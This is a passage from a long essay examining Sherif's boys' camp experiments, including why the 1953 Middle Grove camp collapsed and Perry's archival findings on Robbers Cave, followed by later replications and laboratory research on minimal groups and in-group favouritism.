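The boys were also watching the staff. They resented losing their new friends and wondered why it had happened. One asked what the microphones in the mess-hall rafters were for. Because the staff kept the scores level, both teams accused them of favouritism. A rumour spread that the camp was an experiment in which the boys were supposed to fight each other, and then one boy found a staff notebook full of observations on how the groups were reacting.

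The staff tried harder to turn the teams against each other. They messed up the boys' belongings and waited for the owners to blame the other team, but over several days each quarrel died down. Sherif had rented the site for a fixed period and was running out of time. On the night the staff announced the winners, a staff member demolished a tent, smashed things inside it and trod dirt through the rest.

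The boys came running, and they talked before anyone fought. One team swore it had not touched the tent, and the other team believed it. Both then turned on the adults and refused to fight each other, and Sherif called off the camp. The men on the staff also had a confrontation that night. Some of them had already objected to how far their colleagues were going. Almost sixty years later, one staff member told Perry that he had expected something like watching a rat in a maze, "but you don't push the rat."

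### Why the camp ended

Sherif and colleagues explained the study's early end in two sentences, attributing it to the boys' blaming the camp administration. This is true but incomplete. It reads as though the boys were mistaken, but a staff member really had wrecked the tent.

*Camps, conflict and collectivism* (Reicher and Haslam, 2014) summarises Kelman's unpublished notes, which fit both this account and Perry's. The more the staff tried to stir up conflict, the more the boys suspected that the experimenters were the real out-group, and this suspicion drew the teams together. Sherif decided that any further intervention would only strengthen the boys' suspicion.

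The explanations mostly agree that the boys blamed the staff, knew or guessed that the staff were experimenting on them, and would not fight each other. Only the phrase "unfavorable conditions" obscures this. The 1961 report uses the 1953 boys' friendship choices and their judgments of each other's throws, and it states openly that the camp ended early. *Nick Haslam reviews 'The Lost Boys'* therefore goes too far in repeating the claim from Perry's book that Sherif suppressed the 1953 study. (Nick Haslam is not the Haslam who wrote with Reicher.) However, the Sherifs never published a detailed account of how the camp ended.

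Of the three camps, Middle Grove comes closest to providing evidence against the claim that competition alone is enough to cause hostility. Two teams spent days competing for prizes that only one could win, and they still took each other's word at the end. A defender of the theory can reply that these boys blamed the adults for their troubles, not each other. This reply is fair because the accusations of favouritism, the rumour and the notebook support it, not just the lack of fighting. But the same evidence means that the boys never competed under adults they trusted, so the camp does not show what competition would have done by itself. Staff who want two groups to hate each other can also become their common enemy. Sherif had used an outside softball team as a common enemy in 1949, and Behavioral Scientist describes the resulting peace as temporary.

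Platow and Hunter, who defend the Sherifs, think the two camps turned out differently because the boys of 1953 spent the opening days making friends. In their view, these boys saw the whole camp as "us" and so treated the contests as friendly, while the boys of 1954 had met only their own team. On this reading, the failed 1953 camp was an unplanned experimental condition.

The boys' earlier friendships are hard to accept as the whole explanation, because the boys at the 1949 camp also made friends before the staff split them up, yet the two teams became thoroughly hostile. Suspicion of the staff cannot be the whole explanation either, since some boys in 1949 were suspicious too. One asked Sherif, who was posing as the caretaker, whether his note-taking was part of the study, and another asked why he photographed only the disputes. The comparison is between one camp that became hostile and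 one that did not, and the two differed in a dozen ways, so nobody can say which difference mattered.

Kelman pointed to leadership, the boys' earlier experiences, and how the boys communicated within and between the teams. Communication seems to me the most promising of these, though there are too few cases to say more than that. After both the wrecking of the tent in 1953 and the flag burning at Robbers Cave, the injured side asked before it acted. At Robbers Cave, the Rattlers sent their baseball captain to ask the Eagles whether they had burned the flag, and the Eagles said they had. Both times the boys got a true answer and acted on it, but in 1953 the other team was innocent.

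### What Perry adds about Robbers Cave

Harvey organised the 1954 camp to avoid a repeat of 1953. Perry told The Art of Manliness that Harvey and a fellow student, Jack White, agreed to one last attempt on condition that Sherif did not run it, because he was too volatile and had too much at stake. The money had nearly run out, so they had only four staff, compared with about twelve at Middle Grove, and nobody took over Kelman's role as the study's conscience.

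Sherif and colleagues had already published much of what later readers found shocking. The table compares the published account with what Perry found in the notes or heard from Harvey and the campers.

| Matter | Sherif and colleagues, 1961 | Added by Perry |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The staff fixed the result in the Eagles' favour | Harvey confirmed this and gave the same reason, fear that the Eagles would fall apart |
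| Choice of boys | The staff matched the two groups for skills | Harvey picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive and readier to run down opponents |
| No opening days of friendship | The earlier camps had already shown that friendship did not explain loyalty to the group | The staff also wanted to prevent the friendships that had spoiled the 1953 camp |
| Night raid | The flash of a staff camera dazzled the Eagles | The photographer went along with the raiders, and the Eagles were terrified and crying |
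| Friendly overtures | An Eagle suggested making friends | The staff turned down a boy who wanted to invite the other group to his birthday party |
| Food fights | The cook asked the boys to stop | Two cooks threatened to quit unless Sherif took a stand |

Perry's claim that the staff supplied matches for flag burning would matter most if it concerned the first flag, because that fire set off the rest of the conflict. However, she names no witness and does not say which burning she means. The birthday party is better evidence, since it comes from the camp's own notes. By then the boys knew that another group was in the park, and when the birthday boy asked to invite the other group, the staff said they were busy. The refusal followed the Sherifs' published plan, which called for keeping the groups apart at this stage. Still, at least one boy's first idea was to include the strangers, and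 the staff prevented it.

After the night raid, the Eagles asked the staff to penalise or disqualify the Rattlers, much as players in an ordinary contest can appeal to a referee. The staff ignored the request, and after breakfast the Eagles wrecked the Rattlers' cabin. This sequence does not prove that a penalty would have prevented the second raid, but it is a reason to doubt that the tournament alone caused it.

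Some details in Perry's interview are unreliable. She says the night raid happened on the evening the Eagles won the tournament, but according to the day-by-day account by Sherif and colleagues, it happened two days earlier, and the raid after the tournament took place while the Eagles were out swimming. She seems to have combined the two raids. The 1961 report is more reliable for dates and sequence.

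Sherif's written instructions told the staff not to lead the boys, not to show off skills that might make them popular, and to keep a professional distance. The Rattlers' name is a small sign of how poorly the staff followed these instructions. In 2013 Perry brought together two former Rattlers, Bill Snipes and Ovis Smith, who had not met for 59 years. Both vividly remembered a canoe trip on which they saw two snakes pulling at the same frog. The man in the boat drew a gun and shot the snakes, and according to Perry the boys named their group after the incident. She concludes that the boys saw him as one of their own.

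Reicher and Haslam argue that the boys also learned from the staff's inaction that hostility was acceptable. Adults at an ordinary summer camp of the 1950s would have broken up bullying or a food fight, and some of the boys knew this from brothers and sisters who had been to one. The observers at Sherif's camps instead recorded such incidents as signs of a forming hierarchy. One former camper, Walt, remembered joining others in throwing bricks at an old piano until they had destroyed it, with no adult telling them to stop. The theory relies on hostility being tolerated, and at Robbers Cave that tolerance came largely from the experimenters.

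### What the campers and their parents knew

The researchers never told the boys that they had been in an experiment. The boys found out more than half a century later, when Perry wrote to them. Several wanted to know what they had been tested for and whether they had passed.

The former campers' memories are mixed, and Perry's summaries of them have changed. In 2014 she wrote that none of the handful she had spoken to remembered the camp as happy. Later she told The Art of Manliness that some had very happy memories of parts of it, such as the truck ride near the end of the Robbers Cave camp, when all the boys sat together in the dust. Smith mostly remembered being homesick and how good it felt to see his parents again.

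Doug Griset, a Panther at Middle Grove who became a county judge, told a harsher story, which has been published in two versions. In Perry's 2014 article, the staff made him catcher although he was among the smallest boys there, a runner knocked him down, and two nights later he had stomach pains so bad that the staff marched him back through the woods at four in the morning. His parents collected him from hospital. In the New Statesman's 2018 interview with Perry, a baseball knocked him out and the "hospital" was the camp's medical wing. The difference is a reason not to rely on the details of any one recollection, though it does not cast doubt on the injury. Griset thought the camp had done him no harm that he knew of and may have toughened him, but he considered it morally wrong.

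Another camper, Dwayne, wondered whether the camp had taught him to settle disputes by fighting, as he began to do a couple of years later. We can't tell from his life alone whether it did, because boys that age also start fighting for other reasons.

Parents knew from the letters and consent forms that the camps were for research, but they did not know what kind. In 1953 Sussman wrote to them that the purpose was "simply to study the best programs and procedures for campers" that would develop cooperative and spiritual living, and he did not mention conflict. Perry found that a Schenectady newspaper had revealed the plan two months before the camp opened, in a story about a study of competing groups of boys who are hostile and aggressive toward each other. Griset said his parents would have stopped reading when they saw the names of Yale and the Rockefeller Foundation.

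Haslam objects that deception and "casual cruelty" were typical of research on people at the time. Research ethics rules were sketchy and dealt mainly with medicine, and no committee reviewed a study like this one, so he questions judging Sherif by present standards. This is a reasonable defence of Sherif's character but a weaker defence of the camps, because some people had doubts even then. One junior counsellor withdrew before the 1953 camp for what Sussman called "moral" reasons, though the nature of the objection is unclear. Carolyn Sherif worried that the camp nurse, a conscientious mother, would dislike how the staff treated the boys. Staff at Middle Grove protested while the camp was running.

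### Competition alone, or competition with help

The boys' hostility in 1954 was real. No adult told the Eagles to arm themselves with sticks or fill socks with rocks, and the staff held the boys back several times. Platow and Hunter note that the fighting grew fierce enough to threaten the experiment. Perry's critics can fairly say that she makes the boys sound more peaceful than they were. The record of the raids does not support an interviewer's suggestion to her, at The Art of Manliness, that the boys had wanted to cooperate all along.

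Perry also suspects that the boys reconciled because they were relieved that the adults had finally let them cooperate. Relief may have helped, but it cannot have been enough at first, since the boys threw food at each other again on the evening after they mended the water supply together.

The archives support the claim that adults who control a camp can set up a rivalry that turns into enmity. Staff did this in 1949 and 1954 but failed in 1953, when the boys caught them at it. The three camps provide little support for the stronger claim that competition alone produces enmity, because of how the Sherifs designed them. Sherif and colleagues planned to combine the tournament with staged frustrations, which they reported having tried "with positive results" in 1949. In 1954 the boys burned a flag before the staff had to stage any frustrations, so that camp comes closest to testing the tournament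 by itself. But by then the staff had kept the groups apart, turned down an invitation, and let the boys see that nobody would punish insults.

To separate the effects of competition from those of adult permissiveness, a researcher would need camps with and without a tournament, some run by adults who enforce ordinary rules and some by adults who let things go, for four combinations in all. Competition would not be necessary for hostility if boys in a permissive camp raided each other without a tournament, and it would not be sufficient if boys in a strict camp played the whole tournament and stayed friends. Sherif ran all three of his camps with a tournament and permissive adults, and even then one ended with the teams on the same side.

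## Repeating the camps with other groups

Other researchers could check whether the Sherifs' results depended on the Sherifs by running contests of their own. Sherif and Sherif recognised this danger in *Research on Intergroup Relations*, where they recalled an old dispute among psychologists who asked people to observe their own minds. Investigators at Cornell found sensations but no images, while those at Würzburg found the reverse. Honest researchers, the Sherifs wrote, tend to see the facts that support a hypothesis they cherish. They therefore measured the same thing in several ways, so that name-calling, ratings and errors of judgement all had to agree. This protects against a faulty measure, but if staff steer the boys, every measure records the steered behaviour, so a camp run by other people is a better check.

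Few people have tried to repeat the camps with other groups. Platow and Hunter admit that most social psychologists, themselves included, never create groups that matter as much to their members as the camp groups did, and that colleagues attack the methods and ethics of those who try. The best-known attempts are a camp in Lebanon, a study of English scouts, some work in Soviet youth camps and a series of exercises for managers.

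### Christians and Muslims near Beirut

In 1970, the psychologist Lutfy Diab published a study of a camp for eighteen boys from Beirut. His two teams, the Blue Ghosts and the Red Genies, each had five Christians and four Muslims. Fighting soon broke out between the teams, not between Christians and Muslims. These figures come from a secondary account, David Berreby's book *Us and Them* (2006).

Each team was split almost evenly by religion. In 41 of the 81 possible pairings of a Blue Ghost with a Red Genie, the two boys shared a religion, so if the boys fought the other team without regard to faith, about half of their opponents would have shared their own. A boy who arrived with a grudge against the other religion would have found four or five of its members on his own team.

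Diab's result answers an objection to Robbers Cave. The Sherifs had chosen boys who were as alike as possible, so their result might have held only where no older division competed with the new one. Diab's boys were already divided by religion, and the contest overrode that division. This would not happen everywhere. Sherif and Sherif cite the psychologist Gardner Murphy, who concluded from studies in India that being a "good" Hindu or a "good" Muslim at that time meant believing the nasty things one's group said about the other. Diab's boys may have grown up with a milder norm. Lebanon's civil war was still some years away, and parents who send a son to a mixed camp are probably not the most hostile to the other faith.

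Diab did not set a Christian team against a Muslim one, so his camp did not test whether a religious boundary would have made the fighting worse. If later accounts are right that the fighting grew too fierce for the staff to reach the reconciliation stage, it did not test reconciliation either. And if Diab's staff copied the Sherifs' hands-off manner along with their tournament, the boys' hostility could again have come from the contest or from the adults' choice not to intervene.

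### Scouts who knew one another

In *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments* (1983), Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer of the University of Sheffield studied scouts at camp who already knew each other well, whereas the Sherifs had worked hard to ensure that their boys were strangers.

Scouts are in one respect better subjects than the boys at Robbers Cave, because a scout group already has its own past, ranks and rules before the experiment begins. Sherif and Sherif insisted that real groups are "historical affairs", and that an experimenter does not make a group by calling a collection of people one.

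The Sherifs' account predicts that solidarity within each group should rise during the camp, but among the scouts it fell. Part of the explanation may be that the Sherifs' boys arrived as strangers, while the scouts had been friends for years. Two weeks of shared meals and tents will raise solidarity among strangers with or without a rival group, but friends start with high solidarity, which a rainy week of camping can easily lower. If so, some of the solidarity that the Sherifs credited to conflict came from living together.

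However, solidarity can rise even among people who have long known each other. Sherif and Sherif mention Kenneth Clark's observation in Little Rock, Arkansas, a centre of the fight over school desegregation, that citizens became more united when their constitutional rights were under threat. The scouts may not have become more united because they had much less to lose in a camp contest than those citizens did.

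The scouts also seem to have stayed on good terms with their rivals, but sources explain this differently. Psychology Rocks' *Sherif's Robbers Cave (1954) Treasure Hunt Quiz* (2016), a teaching handout, reports that the researchers could not create hostility and credits the scouts' settled norm of cooperation. Platow and Hunter give the same explanation as for the Sherifs' 1953 camp, that a shared sense of "us" kept the contests friendly. In their own summary, however, Tyerman and Spencer write that relations between the groups, their cooperation and their performance all reflected differences in the groups' composition and motivation, which suggests that some groups got on better than others.

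A norm of cooperation is a plausible cause, but the handout infers the norm from the peace it is supposed to explain. To show that the norm kept the peace, a researcher would have to measure, before the contest, how strongly each group held it, and then see whether the groups that held it most strongly quarrelled least. A shared sense of "us" would need the same test.

Tyerman and Spencer called their study a critical test, but they found substantial support for the Sherifs' hypotheses on ego involvement (roughly, how personally a member takes the group's affairs) and on how individuals respond to appeals for cooperation between groups. Such appeals deserve more attention than they got at Robbers Cave, where the boys stopped throwing food after the cook asked them to.

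### Soviet campers and American managers

In 1984 the Soviet social psychologist Galina Andreeva published an English account of research in youth camps. Textbooks, which usually give it a sentence or two, report that children favoured their own group more while the groups competed at sports, and less once the groups had worked together on a farm. Both changes are in the same direction as those the Sherifs found. Official Soviet morality prized collective effort, but schools and factories also held official contests between teams, so the children were used to rivalry. Summaries without figures don't show how large the changes were, and the study should count for little until it is compared in full with the others.

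Favouring one's own group also differs from wanting to hurt another. Brown (1995), in *Prejudice*, describes a survey in which Struch and Schwartz asked Israelis about an ultraorthodox religious sect. Respondents rated their own group and the sect, and said whether they would support steps against the sect, such as boycotting its shops. Those who saw a sharper conflict of interests were much readier to support such steps, but their preference for their own group was unrelated to the conflict they saw. A rise in favouritism among Soviet campers is therefore not the same as a rise in enmity.

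The same caution applies to the work of Robert Blake and Jane Mouton, American psychologists who ran training courses for managers in the early 1960s. In their usual exercise, several groups each solved the same problem, and then one solution had to win. Members tended to rate their own group's solution above the rival one. Representatives sent to settle which solution was better mostly held out for their own group's.

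Sherif and Sherif say in a single sentence, without numbers, that Blake and Mouton repeated the essentials of the camps with adults in industry and confirmed the major conclusions. They also had ties to Blake and Mouton, since Muzafer Sherif edited the 1962 book in which the pair published a chapter on disputes between unions and management. The claim is broad, because the major conclusions include hostile stereotypes, the failure of mere contact and the gradual success of superordinate goals. Managers in a training exercise may overrate their own work and refuse to concede, but they would hardly stage anything like the cabin raids, because they have careers to protect and go back to their jobs afterwards.

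Still, the managers were adults who knew they were taking part in an exercise, and they took their group's side anyway. Knowing about an experiment does not by itself end a rivalry, so the boys who turned on the staff in 1953 probably did so more out of anger at having been tricked than because they knew they were in an experiment.

### Acquaintance, norms and leaders

Brown thinks that acquaintance offers little protection against hostility, because hostility followed even in the Sherifs' camps where the staff had split up new friends. He calls this a vivid illustration of how the relationship between groups can transform friendships "almost at the drop of a hat". His description fits the 1949 camp but not the 1953 camp.

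Perhaps boys need the years that scouts spend together, rather than a few days, to form friendships strong enough to count on. A boy who knows a rival well can judge whether he is the sort to wreck a tent, and may also see both teams as part of a larger group. In a study Brown reports, Haslam and colleagues asked Australian students to describe Americans just after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and again when Iraq withdrew in early 1991. The students' view of Americans worsened most when the questionnaire mentioned only Australia, Britain and the United States. Their view was more stable when it also mentioned Iraq and the Soviet Union, apparently because the wider list led them to see Americans as "us" rather than "them". Belonging to the same scout movement might have a similar effect, although rating a nation on paper is very different from sharing a campsite with a rival.

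The effect of norms is clearest in everyday life. Schools hold matches every week in which only one side can win, and very few end with one team ransacking the other's changing room. Players who foul expect the referee to punish them and their own teachers to be ashamed of them. The Sherifs' theory already allows for this restraint. The scout study adds a research case in which a contest between real groups seems to have stayed within the rules.

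The evidence on leaders is thinner. Sherif and Sherif tell of a boy of high rank who went alone to make peace with the other group. The other group threw him out, and his own group thought him something of a traitor. In the 1949 camp, one leader lost heart as his group kept losing, and another boy took over. Both cases suggest that boys who lead a group in a contest have little freedom to calm it.

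The way adults lead a group of boys can affect how much the boys fight. Tyerman and Spencer cite a 1939 experiment in which Kurt Lewin, Ronald Lippitt and Ralph White put small clubs of ten-year-old boys under men who led them in different styles. Aggression changed with the style of leadership, and it was high in clubs whose leader mostly left the boys alone. These clubs were not competing for a prize, so the experiment is evidence about fighting in general. But the Sherifs asked their observers to behave much like the leaders who left the boys alone.

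### How much five camps can show

The table lists the five camps in which boys' teams competed. It leaves out Andreeva's work, because the summaries of it give too little detail, and the managers, who did not live in camps.

| Camp | Acquaintance before the contest | Hostility between teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sherifs, 1949 | A few days, with friends then separated | Strong |
| Sherifs, 1953 | A few days, with friends then separated | Flared up and faded |
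| Sherifs, 1954 | None | Strong |
| Diab | Probably none, if he followed the Sherifs' plan | Strong |
| Tyerman and Spencer | Knew each other well | Apparently little |

Both camps of strangers became hostile, but only one of the three others did. If acquaintance made no difference and the camps were otherwise alike, the chance that both camps of strangers would be among the three hostile ones is 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%. The pattern is too likely to arise by chance to establish that acquaintance matters, but it is a reason to investigate. With three camps of strangers and three of friends, if three camps turned hostile, the chance that they would all be camps of strangers would be 1 in 20.

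Even a perfect split between the camps would not show which condition mattered. The scouts differed from the boys at Robbers Cave in how well they knew each other, the rules they were used to and the adults who ran their camp, as well as in country and decade. If each of the first three conditions is either present or absent, there are eight possible kinds of camp but only five camps to compare, and two of those probably had the same combination of strangers and permissive adults.

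The published cases may also be a skewed sample, because a camp that ends in raids is more likely to be written up than a contest that goes well. Contests therefore probably turn hostile less often than the camps suggest, and the camps provide little evidence about ordinary contests that stay peaceful.

More three-week camps like the Sherifs' would be hard to justify now because they depend on deceiving children and letting them fight. Existing contests between scout groups or school teams would be easier to study. Researchers could ask members beforehand how well they know their rivals and what their leaders would do about a foul, then record the quarrels over a season. Such a study could not assign boys to compete against friends or strangers, but it could cover hundreds of contests, compared with five for the camps.

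## Laboratory experiments on group division, contests and scarcity

The Sherifs' camps differed from one another in many ways at once, whereas a laboratory lets a researcher change one thing at a time. Henri Tajfel, a Polish-born psychologist at the University of Bristol, had survived German prisoner-of-war camps because his captors never learned that he was Jewish, and after the war he discovered that he had lost nearly all his family and friends. According to Ellemers and Scheepers, he planned to begin with groups that had no history of antagonism or anything else known to cause conflict, then add one feature at a time until conflict appeared. He intended these first groups only as a starting point, but their members already favoured their own side.

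### Groups formed on almost nothing

*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reported experiments in which boys of fourteen and fifteen guessed how many dots they saw on a screen, or chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately that his answers placed him in a particular group, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group, but they actually assigned the boys at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Psychologists call a group formed on such a trivial or random basis, with no history, contact or competition, a minimal group.

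Each boy then divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group name. He did this by picking one column from a printed table, and he could never give money to himself. One of the tables, which Brown reproduces, offered these thirteen pairs of rewards:

| Recipient | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the Klee group | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
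| Member of the Kandinsky group | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose the boy choosing belongs to the Kandinsky group. The first column gives his fellow member 19, the most he can get, and has the largest total, 44, but it leaves the Klee boy 6 ahead. Each step to the right takes 1 from the Kandinsky boy and 2 from the Klee boy, so they draw level at 13 each, and after that the Kandinsky boy leads. On average, boys in the Kandinsky group chose a point between 13/13 and 12/11. Compared with the first column, this gave their own member 6 to 7 units less and reduced the total by 18 to 21, but it kept the Klee boy from coming out ahead.

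A boy who cared only about equality would also pick 13/13. To tell the two motives apart, the experimenters showed each table a second time with the group names swapped. If a boy's own group is on the top row, the first column offers the most for his side, the largest total and the biggest lead, while a boy who wants equality will still choose 13/13. Tajfel and colleagues concluded from such comparisons that the size of the total had no significant effect on the boys' choices. Profit for their own group did have an effect, but the wish for the largest possible difference between the groups had the clearest effect.

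The boys' favouritism was still moderate. In another table, every column added up to 23, running from 18/5 to 5/18, and the average choice lay between 14/9 and 13/10 in favour of the boy's own group, roughly a third of the way from an even split to the most one-sided column. This average could arise if every boy favoured his group slightly or if a minority favoured it as much as possible. The difference matters for any claim about human nature, and later work suggests that people do vary. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) cites experiments in which some participants discriminated and others did not.

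Two years before Tajfel's experiments appeared, Jacob Rabbie and Murray Horwitz ran a similar study with Dutch schoolchildren who did not know one another. They randomly divided the children into groups of four, called "green" and "blue", supposedly for administrative reasons. Some of the children then learned that there were too few transistor radios to reward everybody and that a coin toss would decide which group got them. These children rated members of their own group more favourably than members of the other. Children who had only the colour labels showed no such bias, so Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that people need to share a fate before they favour their group. Brown reports that when they later repeated the labels-only condition with more children, they did find some bias.

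The study resembled the Sherifs' tournament on a small scale in that only one group could have the radios. A coin toss decided which group got them, however, so the losers could hardly blame the winners. The children's ratings are evidence only of favouritism, not of a wish to harm the other group.

### How much the minimal groups count against the theory

Tajfel and his colleagues had produced bias without any prior conflict of interest. Tajfel and Turner therefore argued that people can act as members of a group without such a conflict, and they offered their own theory to supplement realistic conflict theory, not replace it. The experiments do contradict the claim that bias requires a conflict of interest if "bias" covers any preference for one's own side.

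A defender of the Sherifs could reply that the tables themselves introduced competition. In the table where every column adds to 23, a boy cannot give one recipient more without giving the other less, so the experimenters had set up a zero-sum division. This reply holds for that table but not for the one above, where both recipients do best at the same end and the boys turned down an option that was better for both sides.

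The better defence is that the experiments measured something milder than the hostility the theory was meant to explain. The boys handed small sums to strangers, and nobody insulted or raided anyone. Their behaviour resembled enmity in one respect, since they accepted less for their own side to keep the other from getting ahead. But if they had been bent on harm, they would have chosen the far end of the table, where the Klee boy gets 1, instead of stopping close to equality.

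The minimal group effect has held up well. Brown counts more than twenty replications in several countries by the early 1980s. *Minimal Group Effect*, an overview of more recent work by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, calls the effect fairly reliable overall and describes a study in which Americans showed more bias than Japanese. The widest comparison is *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Spuntrup, 2025), which also used webcams to track where participants looked as they decided. People favoured their own minimal group in all twenty countries, but the strength of the bias varied with how individualistic each society was and how well its government worked.

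This bias does not necessarily measure prejudice in ordinary life. In *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes in minority and majority race children*, Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025) found the minimal group effect in their sample of children as a whole, but a child's bias toward the artificial group was unrelated to the child's preference for a racial group. *PSA008*, a plan for a large study by the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, addresses the same question in adults in many countries by comparing bias toward a minimal group with bias toward a first cousin and toward a fellow national.

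Pechar and Kranton collected 84 experiments from 64 articles published between 1970 and 2015 to find out what makes the bias stronger. They gave each experiment a 1 if the factor it tested clearly increased discrimination, a 0 if it did not and a half if the evidence was mixed, and then averaged the scores. The two best-supported factors were how strongly people identified with their group, for instance because they had chosen it, and which norm the experimenters had brought to mind. Participants discriminated more after thinking about loyalty or competition between groups, and less after thinking about equality.

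This method counts how often an effect appeared, ignores its size, and weights small and large experiments equally. But the result on norms has some relevance to the camps. If people in a cubicle favour their group more after a few words about competition, then the Sherifs' announcement of a tournament may have worked both by setting the boys' interests against each other and by conveying how teams are supposed to behave.

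A second division can also weaken the first. In an experiment that Brown describes, boys and girls played games around a table, and each sex thought its own members had done better. In another version, the experimenters gave red pens to the boys on one side and the girls next to them, gave blue pens to the rest, and casually called them the Reds and the Blues. The bias between boys and girls disappeared. Divisions outside the laboratory can be harder to weaken. When psychologists asked Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh about people who shared their religion, their nationality, both or neither, the respondents rated people of their own religion well and people of the other religion much worse, whatever their nationality. In the Lebanese camp, which mixed Christians and Muslims, the division into teams did override religion, so the teams evidently mattered more to the boys than the colour of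 a pen.

### Why people favour a meaningless group

Tajfel first suggested that the boys were following a general norm, learned elsewhere, of siding with one's own group. He later found this unsatisfactory, because one can explain any behaviour by saying there is a norm for it, which leaves open where the norm came from.

Tajfel had another idea from his earlier work on how people judge objects. He and a colleague had shown people eight lines, each a little under a centimetre longer than the last. When the four shorter lines carried the letter A and the four longer ones the letter B, people judged the gap between the longest A and the shortest B to be about twice its real size. Labels, then, exaggerate differences between categories. Brown thinks the boys with the money also exaggerated the difference between groups. They knew only each recipient's code number and group, so they could make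 the groups distinct only by paying them different amounts.

This accounts for a difference between the groups, but it doesn't explain why the boy's own group should get the larger share. Social identity theory, which Tajfel developed with John Turner, explains this by proposing that people derive part of their identity from the groups they belong to. They want to think well of themselves, and therefore of their groups, and they can judge a group's worth only by comparing it with others. A boy in the Klee group can give his group some worth by putting it ahead of the Kandinsky group, and he cares more about that lead than about how much money his group gets. The theory therefore predicts what the boys did in the table above.

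The theory also makes predictions about self-esteem, for which the evidence is mixed. If people favour their group to feel better, then doing so should raise their self-esteem, and people with low self-esteem should do it most. According to Rivera et al. (2024), a 1998 review found more support for the first prediction than for the second, and a 2000 meta-analysis of 34 studies found that people with high self-esteem favoured their group more, which contradicts the second. Defenders of the theory answer that most of these studies measured how people feel about themselves in general, when they should have measured how people feel about themselves as group members. That may be right, but the self-esteem part of the theory still has little direct support.

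A simpler explanation is that the boys expected something back. A boy could not pay himself, but he knew that other boys were filling in the same tables, and he may have assumed that members of his group would favour him if they all favoured one another. Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari called this "bounded reciprocity", because people expect favours to be returned only within their own group. Rabbie and his colleagues tested the idea by changing which group determined participants' payments. When participants knew that their payment would come from the other group, their favouritism fell sharply, and some even favoured the other group.

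This result is awkward for social identity theory and fits the Sherifs' view fairly well, since it makes bias depend on who can help or obstruct whom. But reciprocity can't be the whole explanation. Ellemers and Scheepers point out that people also favour their minimal group when they hand out worthless points, rate personality traits, and judge creative work supposedly made by the two groups. People can't expect repayment for praising a stranger's drawing. Pechar and Kranton found one experiment that supported the reciprocity explanation and another that contradicted it. Probably several motives produce the same behaviour, and which one matters most depends on the task.

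A recent experiment raises the possibility that sorting people into groups was never needed to produce discrimination. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual random differences* (2025) reports work by Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey in which people who had not been sorted into groups still divided money unequally, favouring a person who resembled them in some trivial way. Ramsey suggests that noticing a difference sets off a conflict signal in the brain and unpleasant feelings, so that sameness feels better. If so, a boy in the Klee group may have favoured another Klee boy simply because he thought they liked the same painter.

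Similarity probably explains some of the favouritism in Tajfel's experiments, but it can't explain all of it. In a 1973 experiment, Michael Billig and Tajfel told some boys that they had been grouped at random, so that members had nothing in common except the label. These boys still favoured their own group, and did so more than boys who had learned only that some recipients shared their taste in paintings.

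### Helping one's own side or hurting the other

Tajfel's tables cannot show whether a boy wants his side to have more or the other side to have less, because every column sets both amounts. Some evidence suggests that the first motive is the usual one. In several of the experiments that Pechar and Kranton reviewed, people discriminated less between groups when dividing something unpleasant than when dividing rewards. Other experiments found no such difference, and in one, members of a minority or low-status group discriminated equally in both cases.

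Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) designed a game to separate the two motives, in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*. Two groups of three people play. Each player receives ten tokens and decides how to use each one:

- A token that the player keeps is worth 2 units of money to him.
- A token in the first pool gives 1 unit to each of the three members of his own group, himself included, and does nothing to the other group.
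- A token in the second pool also gives 1 unit to each member of his own group, but takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

A player who puts a token in either pool gives up 2 units and gets 1 back, while the other two group members gain 1 each. A selfish player therefore keeps all his tokens. If all three members put all their tokens in the first pool, each ends up with 30 units, compared with 20 if they all keep them. If both groups put everything in the second pool, each player gains 30 units and loses 30, ending up with nothing.

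Tokens put in the second pool harm the other group, and the player pays the same for either pool, so anyone with even a slight wish to see the other group do badly should prefer the second. Yet players who contributed put nearly all their tokens in the first pool, which harmed nobody. When group members could talk to one another before playing, they contributed more, but again to the first pool.

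Halevy and his colleagues also ran a version without the harmless pool, in which players could help their own group only by hurting the other. Players did contribute to the harmful pool in this version. An observer who saw only this second game would have concluded that the players were hostile, although the same kind of people avoided doing harm when they had another way to help their group. Many real conflicts are closer to the second game. The soldiers who said they fought so as not to let their outfit down could not help their comrades without harming the enemy.

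Three students who have just met have no reason to hate three others, so Ori Weisel and Robert Böhm (2015) used the game with supporters of rival German football clubs and political parties. They were also reluctant to harm the other side, except when the dispute between the groups was moral. Stronger enmity between the groups had an effect mainly when people could express it by withholding help. In Ethiopia, Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch (2022), in *Are strangers just enemies you have not yet met?*, compared members of three existing groups whose relations with the other group in the experiment were either neutral or hostile. Hostile relations did not strengthen in-group bias, but people from more homogeneous groups showed more of it.

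Generosity and bias toward one's own group are easy to confuse, even in a single person. Someone who gives 10 units to a member of his group and 8 to an outsider is biased, but he is more generous to outsiders than someone who gives 2 to each. The Max Planck Institute's *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (2025) presents a tool that scores the two separately. The researchers tested it in five studies with more than 1,100 people, including football fans and party supporters.

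None of these games contained a real contest for a prize, so they do not directly test the sufficiency claim. They do show that people can be strongly loyal to a group without wanting to hurt its neighbours, which is unexpected on Sumner's view that the same situation produces both loyalty and hatred.

### Fighting over a prize

Economists who study contests most often use a model named after Gordon Tullock. Two players spend money to compete for a prize, and neither gets back what he spends. A player's chance of winning is his share of the total spending, so if one spends 30 and the other 10, the first has a three-quarters chance of winning.

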